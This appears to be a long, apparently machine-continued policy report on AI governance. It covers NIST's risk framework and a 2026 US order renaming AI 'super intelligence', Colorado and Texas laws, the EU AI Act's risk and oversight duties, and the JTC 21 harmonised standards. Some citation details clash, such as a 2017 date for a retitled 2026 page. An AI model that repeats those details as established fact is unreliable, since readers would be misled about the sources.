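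Toney-Wails and colleagues concluded that these differences were not substantial disagreements. In a post on the five-country comparison, however, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thought the differences could hinder technology sharing between countries. Toney-Wails and colleagues are right about principles, since none of the five governments opposes explanation, but CSET's reading is more accurate for a company's compliance staff. A supplier of benefits software may need trained people to talk to claimants in Britain, and using the same word as other countries will not reduce that cost.

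### The White House edits the vocabulary

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST that tests advanced models, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name dropped "safety", but the centre went on testing models. It has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as it appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

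In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to revise the framework to eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A notice above the online edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) repeats the instruction. Taken literally, this would remove very little. Neither "misinformation" nor "climate change" occurs in the framework's chapters or subcategories.

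| Topic to remove | Closest wording in version 1.0 | What an organisation might stop doing if NIST deleted it |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | Govern 3, on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility; Govern 3.1, on a diverse team; Map 1.2, on demographic diversity | Consulting a varied team about risks and documenting who took part |
| Climate change | Measure 2.12, on environmental impact and sustainability | Assessing and documenting the environmental impact of training a model |
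| Misinformation | None; NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI covers the subject | Nothing in the main framework |

The effect on practice depends on how NIST edits these passages. If it renamed Govern 3 "team composition" but still recommended a range of expertise and backgrounds, only the label would change. Deleting Measure 2.12 would remove a recommended activity. Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, doesn't mention any of the three topics, but an editor who read the instruction broadly might cut it. That would affect job applicants far more than a new heading would.

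NIST had not published a revision by August 2026, when its notice still described one as in progress. In July, a year after the White House issued its instruction, the online NIST Core had the same subcategories as in 2023, so NIST still recommended every activity it had recommended then.

NIST changed some of the material around the framework. In January 2025, its framework page pointed readers to a State Department guide on using AI in line with international human rights (NIST, 2025). By June 2026, the guide was missing from NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Organisations lost a pointer to practical advice, although NIST still describes the framework as "rights-preserving" in the framework's text. NIST also kept using the word "trustworthy", and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure".

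A broader change followed on 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The order covers official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). It left existing legal definitions alone for the time being (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

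By the next day, NIST had retitled its general page on AI, now *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), though its menu still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework". The change was less consistent elsewhere. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

The order is unusually good evidence on whether words change requirements, because it replaced a term across the government without asking for different work. For example, in May 2026 more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents, such as cyberattacks and malfunctions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports the findings, uses the term "SI incidents", but the workshop took place four months before the order, so the new term cannot have affected what the participants discussed.

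A week later NIST (2026) issued a draft of its guide to attacks on machine learning, also in the new wording. The draft adds an index of attacks on agents, which are systems that take actions on their own. The index is a change of substance, but the spread of agents explains it better than the new name does. The workshop report followed from the Action Plan, which included instructions for agencies to work on AI incidents and for NIST to delete words.

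The new term "superintelligence" could still affect requirements once it has a legal definition. It usually means an intellect beyond human ability, but the bank regulator OCC (2026), in a framework for its examiners, applies "SI" to the software banks use for ordinary credit decisions and fraud detection. If lawmakers adopted the usual meaning, rules written for "SI" might no longer cover a credit model. If they give the new name to everything they used to call AI, companies will mainly have to update their templates.

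### How state laws use the framework

A voluntary document acquires legal weight when a legislature refers to it, and Colorado and Texas have both referred to NIST's work.

Colorado's AI law, as enacted in 2024, would have required companies that use AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to run a risk management programme. The programme had to be reasonable in light of the latest version of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. The law also offered a defence to a company that found and corrected a violation, if it otherwise complied with one of these frameworks. In 2025 lawmakers moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time for changes. The 2024 text still shows how such a clause works, but it may not reflect what Colorado companies must do now.

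The Texas law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is narrower and mainly prohibits certain intentional uses of AI, such as unlawful discrimination. A company has a defence if it discovered its violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Companies don't have to follow the profile, but doing so may help them if the attorney general sues.

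Both legislatures left courts and attorneys general with the difficult job of deciding what counts as complying with a framework that NIST did not write for anyone to comply with. It lets organisations choose among the subcategories and set their own risk tolerance. A company's best evidence would be its records of the tolerance it set, the tests it ran and what it did about poor results. The triage vendor that documented its 84% could show more such evidence than a competitor that never tested on rural patients, even if the competitor's software were better.

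Because these laws refer to the "latest" or "most recent" version of the framework, the dispute over wording could also affect them. If NIST deleted Measure 2.12, a company relying on the framework under a clause like Colorado's would no longer need an environmental assessment to show that it had followed the current version, even though no state legislator had voted on the change.

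## From trustworthy AI to acceptable risk in the EU AI Act, 2020 to 2024

Colorado and Texas referred to NIST's work, but EU lawmakers wrote detailed technical duties of their own. They mentioned the 2019 ethics guidelines mainly in the recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain a law but impose no duties.

### The word on its way into law

In its February 2020 *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission called trustworthiness "a prerequisite" for the technology's uptake. It also outlined mandatory requirements for high-risk AI on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight.

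The Commission's proposal for an AI Act followed in April 2021. It covered the same subjects, added risk management and quality management, and sorted uses of AI by risk. The Commission wanted to ban uses with "unacceptable" risk and apply most of the duties to high-risk systems. The Council, which represents the member governments, proposed amendments in 2022, and the European Parliament in June 2023. The final Act is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*).

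*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (Ho and Caals, 2024) reports that "trustworthy" and related words appear more than 20 times in the Act. One of the Act's purposes, under Article 1, is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. But the Act does not define "trustworthy", and the technical requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15 do not use the word. Companies therefore have specific duties under the Act, such as keeping logs, but no duty to be trustworthy.

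### Where the seven requirements went

The table traces the expert group's seven requirements into the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). In the Act, a provider develops a system or markets it under its own name, and a deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, uses it.

| Requirement, 2019 | Article | What the provider must do | Lost or added |
|---|---|---|---|
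| Human agency and oversight | 14, 27 | Design the system so that people can monitor it, override its output and stop it | Added: measures against automation bias, the habit of relying too readily on a machine. Article 27, on fundamental rights, binds certain deployers instead |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | Manage risks throughout the system's life; reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Added: tests against thresholds set in advance. Lost: reproducibility |
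| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data; keep track of where they came from | Privacy stays mainly in data protection law |
| Transparency | 11, 12, 13 | Write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, give deployers instructions | Lost: any explanation from the provider to the people affected |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 | Examine the data for bias and take measures against it | Stakeholder participation became voluntary |
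| Societal and environmental well-being | None of these | Nothing specific | Moved mainly to voluntary codes under Article 95 |
| Accountability | 17 | Run a quality management system and assign responsibilities | Added: procedures for reporting serious incidents. Lost: redress from the provider |

Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. CEN-CENELEC's drafting rules require committees to replace that phrase with something verifiable. Article 13 also doesn't help a rejected job applicant, who can instead ask the employer under Article 86 to explain the software's role in the decision. However, *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) found very little clarity about what Article 86 will mean for developers.

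Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. This requirement applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses recruitment software does not have to make this assessment.

Some developers need sensitive personal data to detect bias, so Article 10 of the 2024 Act allowed providers to process it under strict conditions. Lawmakers later moved the subject to a new Article 4a, and the paragraph no longer appears in the European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026.

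Societal and environmental well-being fared worst. In 2023 Parliament wanted to count significant risks to the environment when deciding which systems are high-risk, but the final Article 9 lists only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct on subjects such as energy-efficient programming, AI literacy and diverse development teams, but a vendor can comply with Articles 9 to 17 without ever measuring the electricity its model uses.

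*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) calls the expert group's guidelines the backbone of the Act's approach to trustworthiness. The guidelines did supply most of the subjects, but the Act gives them little legal force. Under Recital 7, the rules for high-risk AI should "take into account" the guidelines, along with a European declaration on digital rights. In *Recital 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), lawmakers recalled the guidelines' seven requirements but renamed them "non-binding ethical principles". They encouraged standards bodies and others to consider these principles, and wanted the principles to serve as a basis for the voluntary codes.

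The Act also revived some of the red lines that the expert group had dropped. Article 5 bans certain kinds of social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. Article 50 requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act does not cover military AI, so it has no rule on autonomous weapons.

### The charge that the Act confuses trust with acceptable risk

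In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue that the Commission's 2021 proposal treats an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. The Commission wanted people to trust AI so that they would use it, and it expected an assessment before sale to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". But the proposal would ban AI with unacceptable risks and allow high-risk AI if the remaining risks were acceptable. Developers would make most of these judgements themselves.

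Laux and colleagues object that an expert's view of a risk cannot determine whether the public should trust a system. People who have suffered discrimination may reasonably distrust an institution whose credentials satisfy everyone else. They also consider it futile to label a complex system "trustworthy" before it goes on sale, because trustworthiness has to be maintained through continuing controls, communication and accountability.

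To find out what does create trust, they reviewed research on AI in the public sector. They searched two databases in April 2022, found 541 papers and kept 71. Of these, 38 were mainly normative, discussing what ought to make AI trustworthy, and 33 were empirical. For the final analysis, they selected papers that examined citizens' trust in public institutions and treated trust as the result to be explained. This left 13 normative papers and nine empirical ones.

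The normative papers favoured public accountability and participation, while the Commission relied on experts. The empirical findings were mixed. In one experiment, people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from human experts, and the algorithm's transparency made little difference. In another, US residents trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones and were less willing to take a case to an algorithm. In a Japanese experiment, people trusted AI-assisted care plans more if they knew that a human was still involved in the decision. None of the nine studies had participants from the EU.

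Laux and colleagues conclude that the Act is unlikely to create well-placed trust by itself. If people find a human overseer reassuring, a developer can gain their trust by adding one who has no real influence. Most citizens cannot examine an AI system, so they must rely on someone else to do it. But under the proposal many providers could assess their own systems, and those that used a notified body could choose which one to pay, giving that body a financial reason to please them.

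This review shows that little was known about trust in public-sector AI, but it is weak evidence that the Act will fail. The nine studies mostly concern reactions to particular uses of AI, such as chatbots and courts, and none tests how a law like the Act affects trust. They also barely cover private uses such as recruitment. The objection to a single judgement before sale applies only partly to the final Act, because Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. But Laux and colleagues are right about how the CE mark works, since a product either has it or doesn't.

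The best defence of the Act is that legislators can regulate risk but not trust. A law can require the vendor of triage software to test it, keep logs and disclose its limitations, and an authority can check compliance. No law can make a patient trust the software, and none should if the software is bad. Laux and colleagues accept much of this, writing that nobody can create trust on command but that contracts and audits can enforce trustworthiness.

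Ho and Caals describe the Act's requirements as "proxies of trustworthiness" that give patients some assurance about a system they cannot examine themselves. *Beyond trustworthy AI* points out that the Act sets no explicit policy goal for human trust, which was a sensible choice by Ho and Caals's reasoning.

The defence justifies the duties better than the use of the word "trustworthy". Lawmakers could have imposed the same duties in a law on "acceptable risk" without suggesting that compliance would make people trust AI. They would still have had to say how much risk is acceptable, and they disagreed about that.

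### How much risk may remain

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions. The final text of Article 9 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to identify and evaluate the known and reasonably foreseeable risks. They must eliminate or reduce risks through design, control those they cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable".

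Article 9 does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. In practice the provider decides first, though an authority may later disagree. Providers must also test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define in advance, but the article contains no figures.

In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission wanted providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) found that this wording closely follows the EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017. That regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. The Commission left this qualification out of its proposal.

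It had interpreted the phrase strictly before. In 2010 it objected to a medical device standard that let manufacturers reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which allows some attention to cost. ISO then clarified that economic considerations could play no part in Europe. The organisations that certify medical devices reported confusion about when manufacturers could stop reducing risks. One source of industry advice suggested keeping economic calculations in a separate document.

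Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore thought the stricter wording could make companies less honest. They preferred Parliament's version, in which residual risk had to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant. Judging reasonableness means weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and its effect on the product's usefulness. They conceded that this involves value judgements and that companies have a financial interest in the result. To limit that problem, they suggested the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) standard, under which a company can refuse a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. They also wanted regulators to provide guidance and the people affected to have a say.

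Suppose a vendor of triage software could still take two precautions:

| Precaution | Cost per year | Patients saved from serious harm per year | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model on rural patients | €1 million | 100 | €10,000 |
| Run a second model on every patient | €20 million | 1 | €20 million |

If the vendor has to reduce risk as far as possible whatever the cost, it must take both precautions. Under ALARP, it must retrain the model but may be able to refuse to run the second model. If it values preventing one serious injury at €2 million and treats costs above five times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, its limit is €10 million per serious injury prevented, so it can refuse. With a multiple of 15, the limit would be €30 million and the vendor would have to run the second model. Somebody has to choose both the value of preventing an injury and the multiple,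 and the choice is hard to defend if patients had no part in it.

The vendor could also mark every patient as urgent, which would cost it almost nothing. The software would then miss no urgent patients, but it would be useless for deciding whom to treat first. A literal reading of "as far as possible" requires this. Both the qualification in the medical device rules and a test of reasonableness avoid that result.

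The final Act combines several drafts. It requires providers to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", a phrase from Parliament. The Council contributed the limit to risks that providers may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Lawmakers did not adopt the phrase "reasonably judged", the role for outside stakeholders or Parliament's proposal to weigh precautions against a system's benefits.

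It is therefore unclear whether the vendor has to run the second model. Running it is technically feasible, which suggests that the vendor must. The Council's limit doesn't help the vendor much, because it only restricts which risks the article covers, and the risk of missed patients is one the vendor can reasonably mitigate by retraining. A better argument for the vendor is that Article 9 calls for "appropriate and targeted" measures and an "appropriate balance" in applying the requirements. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* supports a similar interpretation, based on proportionality and ALARP. This reading seems more workable, but the text does not settle the matter.

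### What earlier law already required

The history of Article 9 suggests that its central test came from medical device law, not the ethics guidelines. Laux and colleagues point out that the guidelines also mention "unacceptable" harm, but the wording of the medical device rules is closer. Most of the other duties also have precedents in EU law, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016.

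| Duty in the AI Act | Earlier EU law | What the AI Act changed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (9) | Medical device rules | Added risks to fundamental rights |
| Data governance (10) | The GDPR's rule on accurate personal data; a GDPR recital on preventing discriminatory effects | Requires providers to examine training data for bias |
| Technical documentation (11) | Product-safety laws | Added details of data and training |
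| Logs (12) | A 2016 directive on data processing by the police | Extended logging to all high-risk AI |
| Instructions (13) | Rules for machinery and medical devices | Added, where appropriate, performance for particular groups |
| Human oversight (14) | Emergency stops on machinery; the GDPR's right to human intervention in fully automated decisions | Made oversight a design duty, including for systems that only advise |
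| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) | Medical device rules on reliable and secure software | Added attacks on training data, and feedback loops |
| Quality management (17) | Medical device rules | Added procedures for managing data |

Lawmakers were open about this inheritance. A recital of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for rules on high-risk AI that are consistent with Regulation 765/2008, the EU's general law on accreditation. The duties on risk management and quality management also fit the product-safety explanation well, since neither was among the main requirements in the 2020 White Paper and both appeared once the Commission drafted the Act as a product law.

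Precedents explain less about which products the Act covers. For example, makers of software that ranks job applicants did not previously have to assess the software's effects on fundamental rights under product-safety rules. The guidelines may have encouraged lawmakers to require this, but the EU's Charter already gave those rights legal force.

The ethics guidelines are more likely to have influenced the AI-specific parts of the Act. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) classifies the individual requirements in Articles 9 to 15. It finds the AI-specific ones concentrated in Articles 10, 13, 14 and 15, while Articles 9, 11 and 12 mostly concern processes and documents. Eight of the 12 requirements in Article 14, on human oversight, are specific to AI. But a requirement can be specific to AI without coming from ethics. For example, security researchers were already studying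 attacks on training data.

The White Paper contains better evidence of influence. After receiving feedback on the expert group's guidelines, the Commission concluded that existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements, but that in many sectors it did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The guidelines thus gave the Commission a list to check existing law against, and the Act has articles on all three subjects.

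Even so, not everything on that list originated in the guidelines. *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes their transparency requirement as "clearly inspired by" the GDPR's articles on information and automated decisions. To that extent, data protection law influenced the AI Act through the ethics guidelines.

Every duty in Articles 9 to 17 seems to have a possible source other than the guidelines. The duty to examine training data for bias goes beyond earlier law, but research on algorithmic discrimination could also have prompted it. The human oversight duty in Article 14 is the closest to an exception. It goes further than the GDPR and mentions a "stop" button, as the expert group's draft checklist did in 2018. The button may come directly from that checklist, though factory machines had emergency stops long before 2018.

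## Writing the European harmonised standards, 2021 to 2026

JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, had to turn phrases in the AI Act, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, into clauses that somebody can verify. By October 2026, only one of its standards for the Act had taken legal effect.

### The Commission's request

The European Commission began discussing standards with CEN and CENELEC when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It sent them its formal request on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The early start gave their joint committee, JTC 21, more time, but its experts had to draft standards for a law that the Parliament and the Council were still changing. In 2025 the Commission replaced the request with a version that follows the final Act.

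The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) wrote *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* shortly after lawmakers adopted the Act. The brief sets out what the standards should contain. Two of the ten subjects in the request, quality management and conformity assessment, are ways to ensure that a provider meets the other duties. For a third, cybersecurity, JRC expected the committee to reuse some controls from the ISO/IEC 27000 family. The table covers the remaining seven.

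| Subject and article | What JRC wanted a standard to require | What JRC thought a general standard might not be able to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (9) | Documented evidence that the provider has identified and addressed the foreseeable risks, including tests of its precautions | The precautions for each system |
| Data governance (10) | Criteria for choosing measures of data quality, and evidence that they suit the risks | Nothing stated |
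| Logging (12) | A minimum set of entries, such as times, versions and user actions, and a tested logging plan | Every event that a system should log |
| Transparency (13) | The content and structure of the information for deployers | Nothing stated |
| Human oversight (14) | Rules for choosing, building in and testing oversight measures | The measures for each system |
| Accuracy (15) | Evidence that the provider's metrics and thresholds are appropriate | The metrics and thresholds for each system |
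| Robustness (15) | Criteria for choosing measures, and the conditions for testing them | A full list of techniques |

JRC wanted providers to justify the performance thresholds they choose, but it did not ask for the standards themselves to set any. Under such a standard, the triage vendor that could get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with an 80% detection rate would also need evidence that 80% is good enough for sorting emergency patients.

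### One framework becomes two standards

JTC 21 planned to introduce the standards with an "AI trustworthiness framework". According to StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard*, the framework would contain terminology, general requirements for all kinds of AI, and a method for adapting them to particular uses. It would also refer readers to more detailed standards and set out who is responsible for what. For example, an employer cannot supervise recruitment software unless the vendor has explained how it works.

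A working group on "societal and foundational aspects" wrote the draft. According to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024), it went to national experts on 12 November 2024, and they had four weeks to comment.

JTC 21 later divided the framework into two drafts. One, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the other, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. ("prEN" marks a draft European standard.)

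The series still has trustworthiness in its title, but its five subjects come from Articles 12 to 15 of the Act. Four of the expert group's seven requirements (privacy, fairness, well-being and accountability) have no part of their own in the series, although a separate draft, prEN 18283, deals with bias.

The rules for harmonised standards give a committee reason to write clauses that correspond to specific legal requirements. In the annex that links a standard to the law, a clause on logging can match Article 12, but there is no article for a clause on trustworthiness in general to match. A "responsible AI framework" would probably have ended up with the same two parts.

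Splitting the requirements between two drafts leaves some problems that neither draft covers. JRC wanted the standards to cover trade-offs and dependencies between requirements, and accuracy and human oversight depend on each other. Recruiters will keep checking recruitment software that makes an obvious mistake every day, but they may stop if it makes one every six months. A provider that improves accuracy, which prEN 18229-2 covers, can therefore weaken human oversight, which prEN 18229-1 covers.

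### Human oversight, from Article 14 to a clause

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A vendor of recruitment software might claim to meet these requirements with an information sheet, a warning message and an off switch.

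JRC wanted the standard to go further. It expected "verifiable outcomes" and criteria for testing whether oversight actually reduces risk, with people taking part in the tests where necessary. Two invented clauses show how much depends on the drafting:

- "The provider shall identify oversight measures appropriate to the intended use."
- "The provider shall insert errors into the system's output, measure what share of them representative users detect, and report the result to deployers."

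The first clause adds almost nothing to Article 14. Under the second, the vendor might plant 50 bad rankings and find that recruiters catch 31 of them, or 62%. With only 50 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 75%, so a good clause would also set a minimum number of errors. It would specify how long recruiters have for each decision, too. Employers would then have a figure for how often recruiters catch bad rankings, though the clause still wouldn't set a pass mark.

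Outsiders cannot easily tell which version prEN 18229-1 resembles more closely. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that all of JTC 21's ongoing projects are confidential. Outsiders can comment on a draft when it reaches public enquiry, but they cannot see the working drafts or the minutes that would show how a clause developed.

Error-detection tests also pose a difficulty for the committee because their results depend on the people taking part. In a reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission listed reproducible tests among its criteria for reviewing the standards, but a second laboratory with more tired or less experienced recruiters could get a different result from the same software. The Commission also listed CEN-CENELEC's rule that requirements should concern the product and not the company. If an employer gives its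 recruiters two seconds per applicant, the vendor cannot fix that by redesigning the product. Article 26 of the Act separately requires employers to assign competent people to oversight.

### Whose risk counts

JTC 21 could base some of its work on ISO/IEC texts. The projects that StandICT.eu listed alongside the framework in 2024 included ISO/IEC texts on logging, accuracy and data quality, and JRC thought that a forthcoming ISO/IEC document on transparency could be a solid foundation. But JRC found that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations using AI and do not cover many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI.

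The conflict was sharpest over ISO/IEC 42001, because ISO and IEC define risk in terms of an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The Act is concerned with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission called the two understandings of risk fundamentally different and ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17, which requires a quality management system.

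Suppose a vendor of recruitment software has two problems and can fix only one this year.

| Problem | Expected loss to the vendor | Harm to applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Slow screens annoy customers | 10% chance of losing a €500,000 contract, or €50,000 | None |
| The software undervalues foreign degrees | 1% chance of a €200,000 legal claim, or €2,000 | 300 qualified people a year miss an interview |

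A vendor that ranks risks by their effect on its own finances will fix the slow screens, even though they are not a risk under the Act's definition.

The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 should bring the 300 applicants to the vendor's attention. If the vendor also made fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, the two definitions would lead to much the same decision. But the Commission was right to reject the standard as a basis for the presumption of conformity, because that presumption applies to every provider that follows a harmonised standard, including those that have not chosen such an objective.

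ISO/IEC and the EU both promised trustworthy AI in their documents, but they defined "risk" differently. Their shared use of "trustworthy" did not reveal this difference. Officials found it when they compared the two definitions, and it led to a new European standard.

### Who writes the clauses

Gornet interviewed JTC 21 experts for the doctoral thesis on the EU's approach. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, because their employers had the resources. Academics and experts from civil society struggled to find the time and money to take part and were often frustrated. Gornet also found that the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many technical specialists, who were under pressure to deliver good standards quickly.

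That confusion is understandable, because an engineer who knows how to measure a camera's error rate has no equivalent method for measuring respect for human dignity. Copying the legal wording is then safest, since nobody can accuse the committee of getting the law wrong. For this reason, Gornet warned that the framework might largely repeat existing requirements. Gornet last updated the thesis in March 2025, so the warning concerns the framework at an early stage.

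The balance of interests in the committee is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The European Commission replied by citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission also considered it reasonable for industry to have a central role, because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards.

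A headcount is not enough to measure company involvement, because experts may contribute different amounts of time. For example, if 55 outside experts each gave two hours a week and 45 company experts each gave ten, the companies would supply 80% of the hours. "Independents" may also include consultants with corporate clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to disclose whom they represent. Nobody outside the committee can check whom the experts represent, because even its internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each one.

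Other interests do have some power. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, the consumer body, has experts in every working group. According to the Commission, ECOS, the environmental coalition, seems mostly to monitor the work. It would have had few clauses to influence, since the Act's main technical duties barely mention the environment.

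### The case for general wording

A general standard has to suit every sector and has to last, but a clause that names a particular technique may be out of date before the Commission cites it. Gornet criticises the results but also thinks the Act's wide coverage makes it hard to write precise requirements.

The Commission's criteria also make it harder for standards to be precise. Under them, standards should not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably. A committee that explains what "effective" oversight means could be accused of interpreting the law, but if it just requires "effective" oversight, it repeats Article 14.

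A committee can still prescribe a test of oversight for many kinds of AI system. The clause on planted errors could apply unchanged to recruitment, triage and exam marking, because each provider would supply its own errors and users.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that amended the Act, is a step towards the standards for particular uses that Gornet favours. In it, the European Union called on the Commission to request further standards for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. But these are to build on the general standards the Commission has already cited, of which there is only one so far.

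### Missed deadlines and new dates

JTC 21 missed the Commission's first deadline of April 2025. In June the Commission extended the deadline to August, and JTC 21 missed that date too. JRC had already reported slow progress in 2024 and blamed it largely on disputes over which new projects to start and what they should cover.

In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission reported problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. Most of these are planning problems, which suggests that two months before the first deadline, JTC 21 was still deciding what each standard was for.

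Lawmakers responded by postponing the high-risk duties, also citing delays in setting up national authorities. The duties for listed uses such as recruitment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Sources differ on when lawmakers adopted the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament briefing gives 29 May 2026, but EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June, and the regulation is dated 8 July. The May date is probably an error for June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

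The delay also affects which products will have to comply. Under the Act's transitional rule, as the European Union explained it in the Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the duties begin can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, unless the design changes significantly. A vendor could therefore release recruitment software in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years. This gives the vendor a reason to avoid large changes, possibly including ones that would make the software fairer.

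The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready. Public enquiry on EN 18286 began on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, and the Commission cited the standard 50 weeks later. At that pace, a standard would have to enter enquiry by about 18 December 2026 to be cited by 2 December 2027, and providers would have no time to apply it before their duties began.

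If standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### EN 18286, the first cited standard

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement of the citation to 19 October, five days after the citation took effect.

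The standard supports Article 17, which lists 13 elements of a quality management system. A vendor of triage software needs, among other things, a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for testing before and after release, a system for managing data, and a plan for monitoring the product in use. It also needs a procedure for reporting serious incidents and a record of who is responsible for what.

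Much of this will look familiar to a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system. The British standards body BSI, on its sales page *BS EN 18286:2026*, advises such companies to use a mapping between their existing system and their obligations under the Act. The main difference is the purpose. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" here means compliance. A vendor can no longer choose its own objectives and show that it meets them, because the law sets the main ones.

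The word "trustworthy" seems to have had little influence on EN 18286. The standard's title refers to "regulatory purposes", and Article 17 of the AI Act resembles the quality management rules for medical devices. CEN-CENELEC did use the word in its announcement, which promised "trustworthy, secure, and responsible AI".

The extent of the legal benefit is slightly uncertain. Smith says the standard is intended to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, but the European Commission's revised request described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. The Omnibus refers more broadly to "requirements or obligations", which allows Smith's reading. Citing the standard would also make little sense if it gave no presumption of conformity with Article 17.

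On either reading, a vendor that follows EN 18286 gains no presumption that its software is accurate, robust or open to human oversight. JTC 21 was still developing the standards on those subjects in October 2026. The Omnibus also extended a simplified form of quality management from the smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones, so many start-ups may not need everything in EN 18286.

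### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights, in addition to technical choices.

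In *James Elliott Construction*, the Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The campaign group concluded from these judgments that the public should also be able to see who writes the standards, whom they work for and what they discuss.

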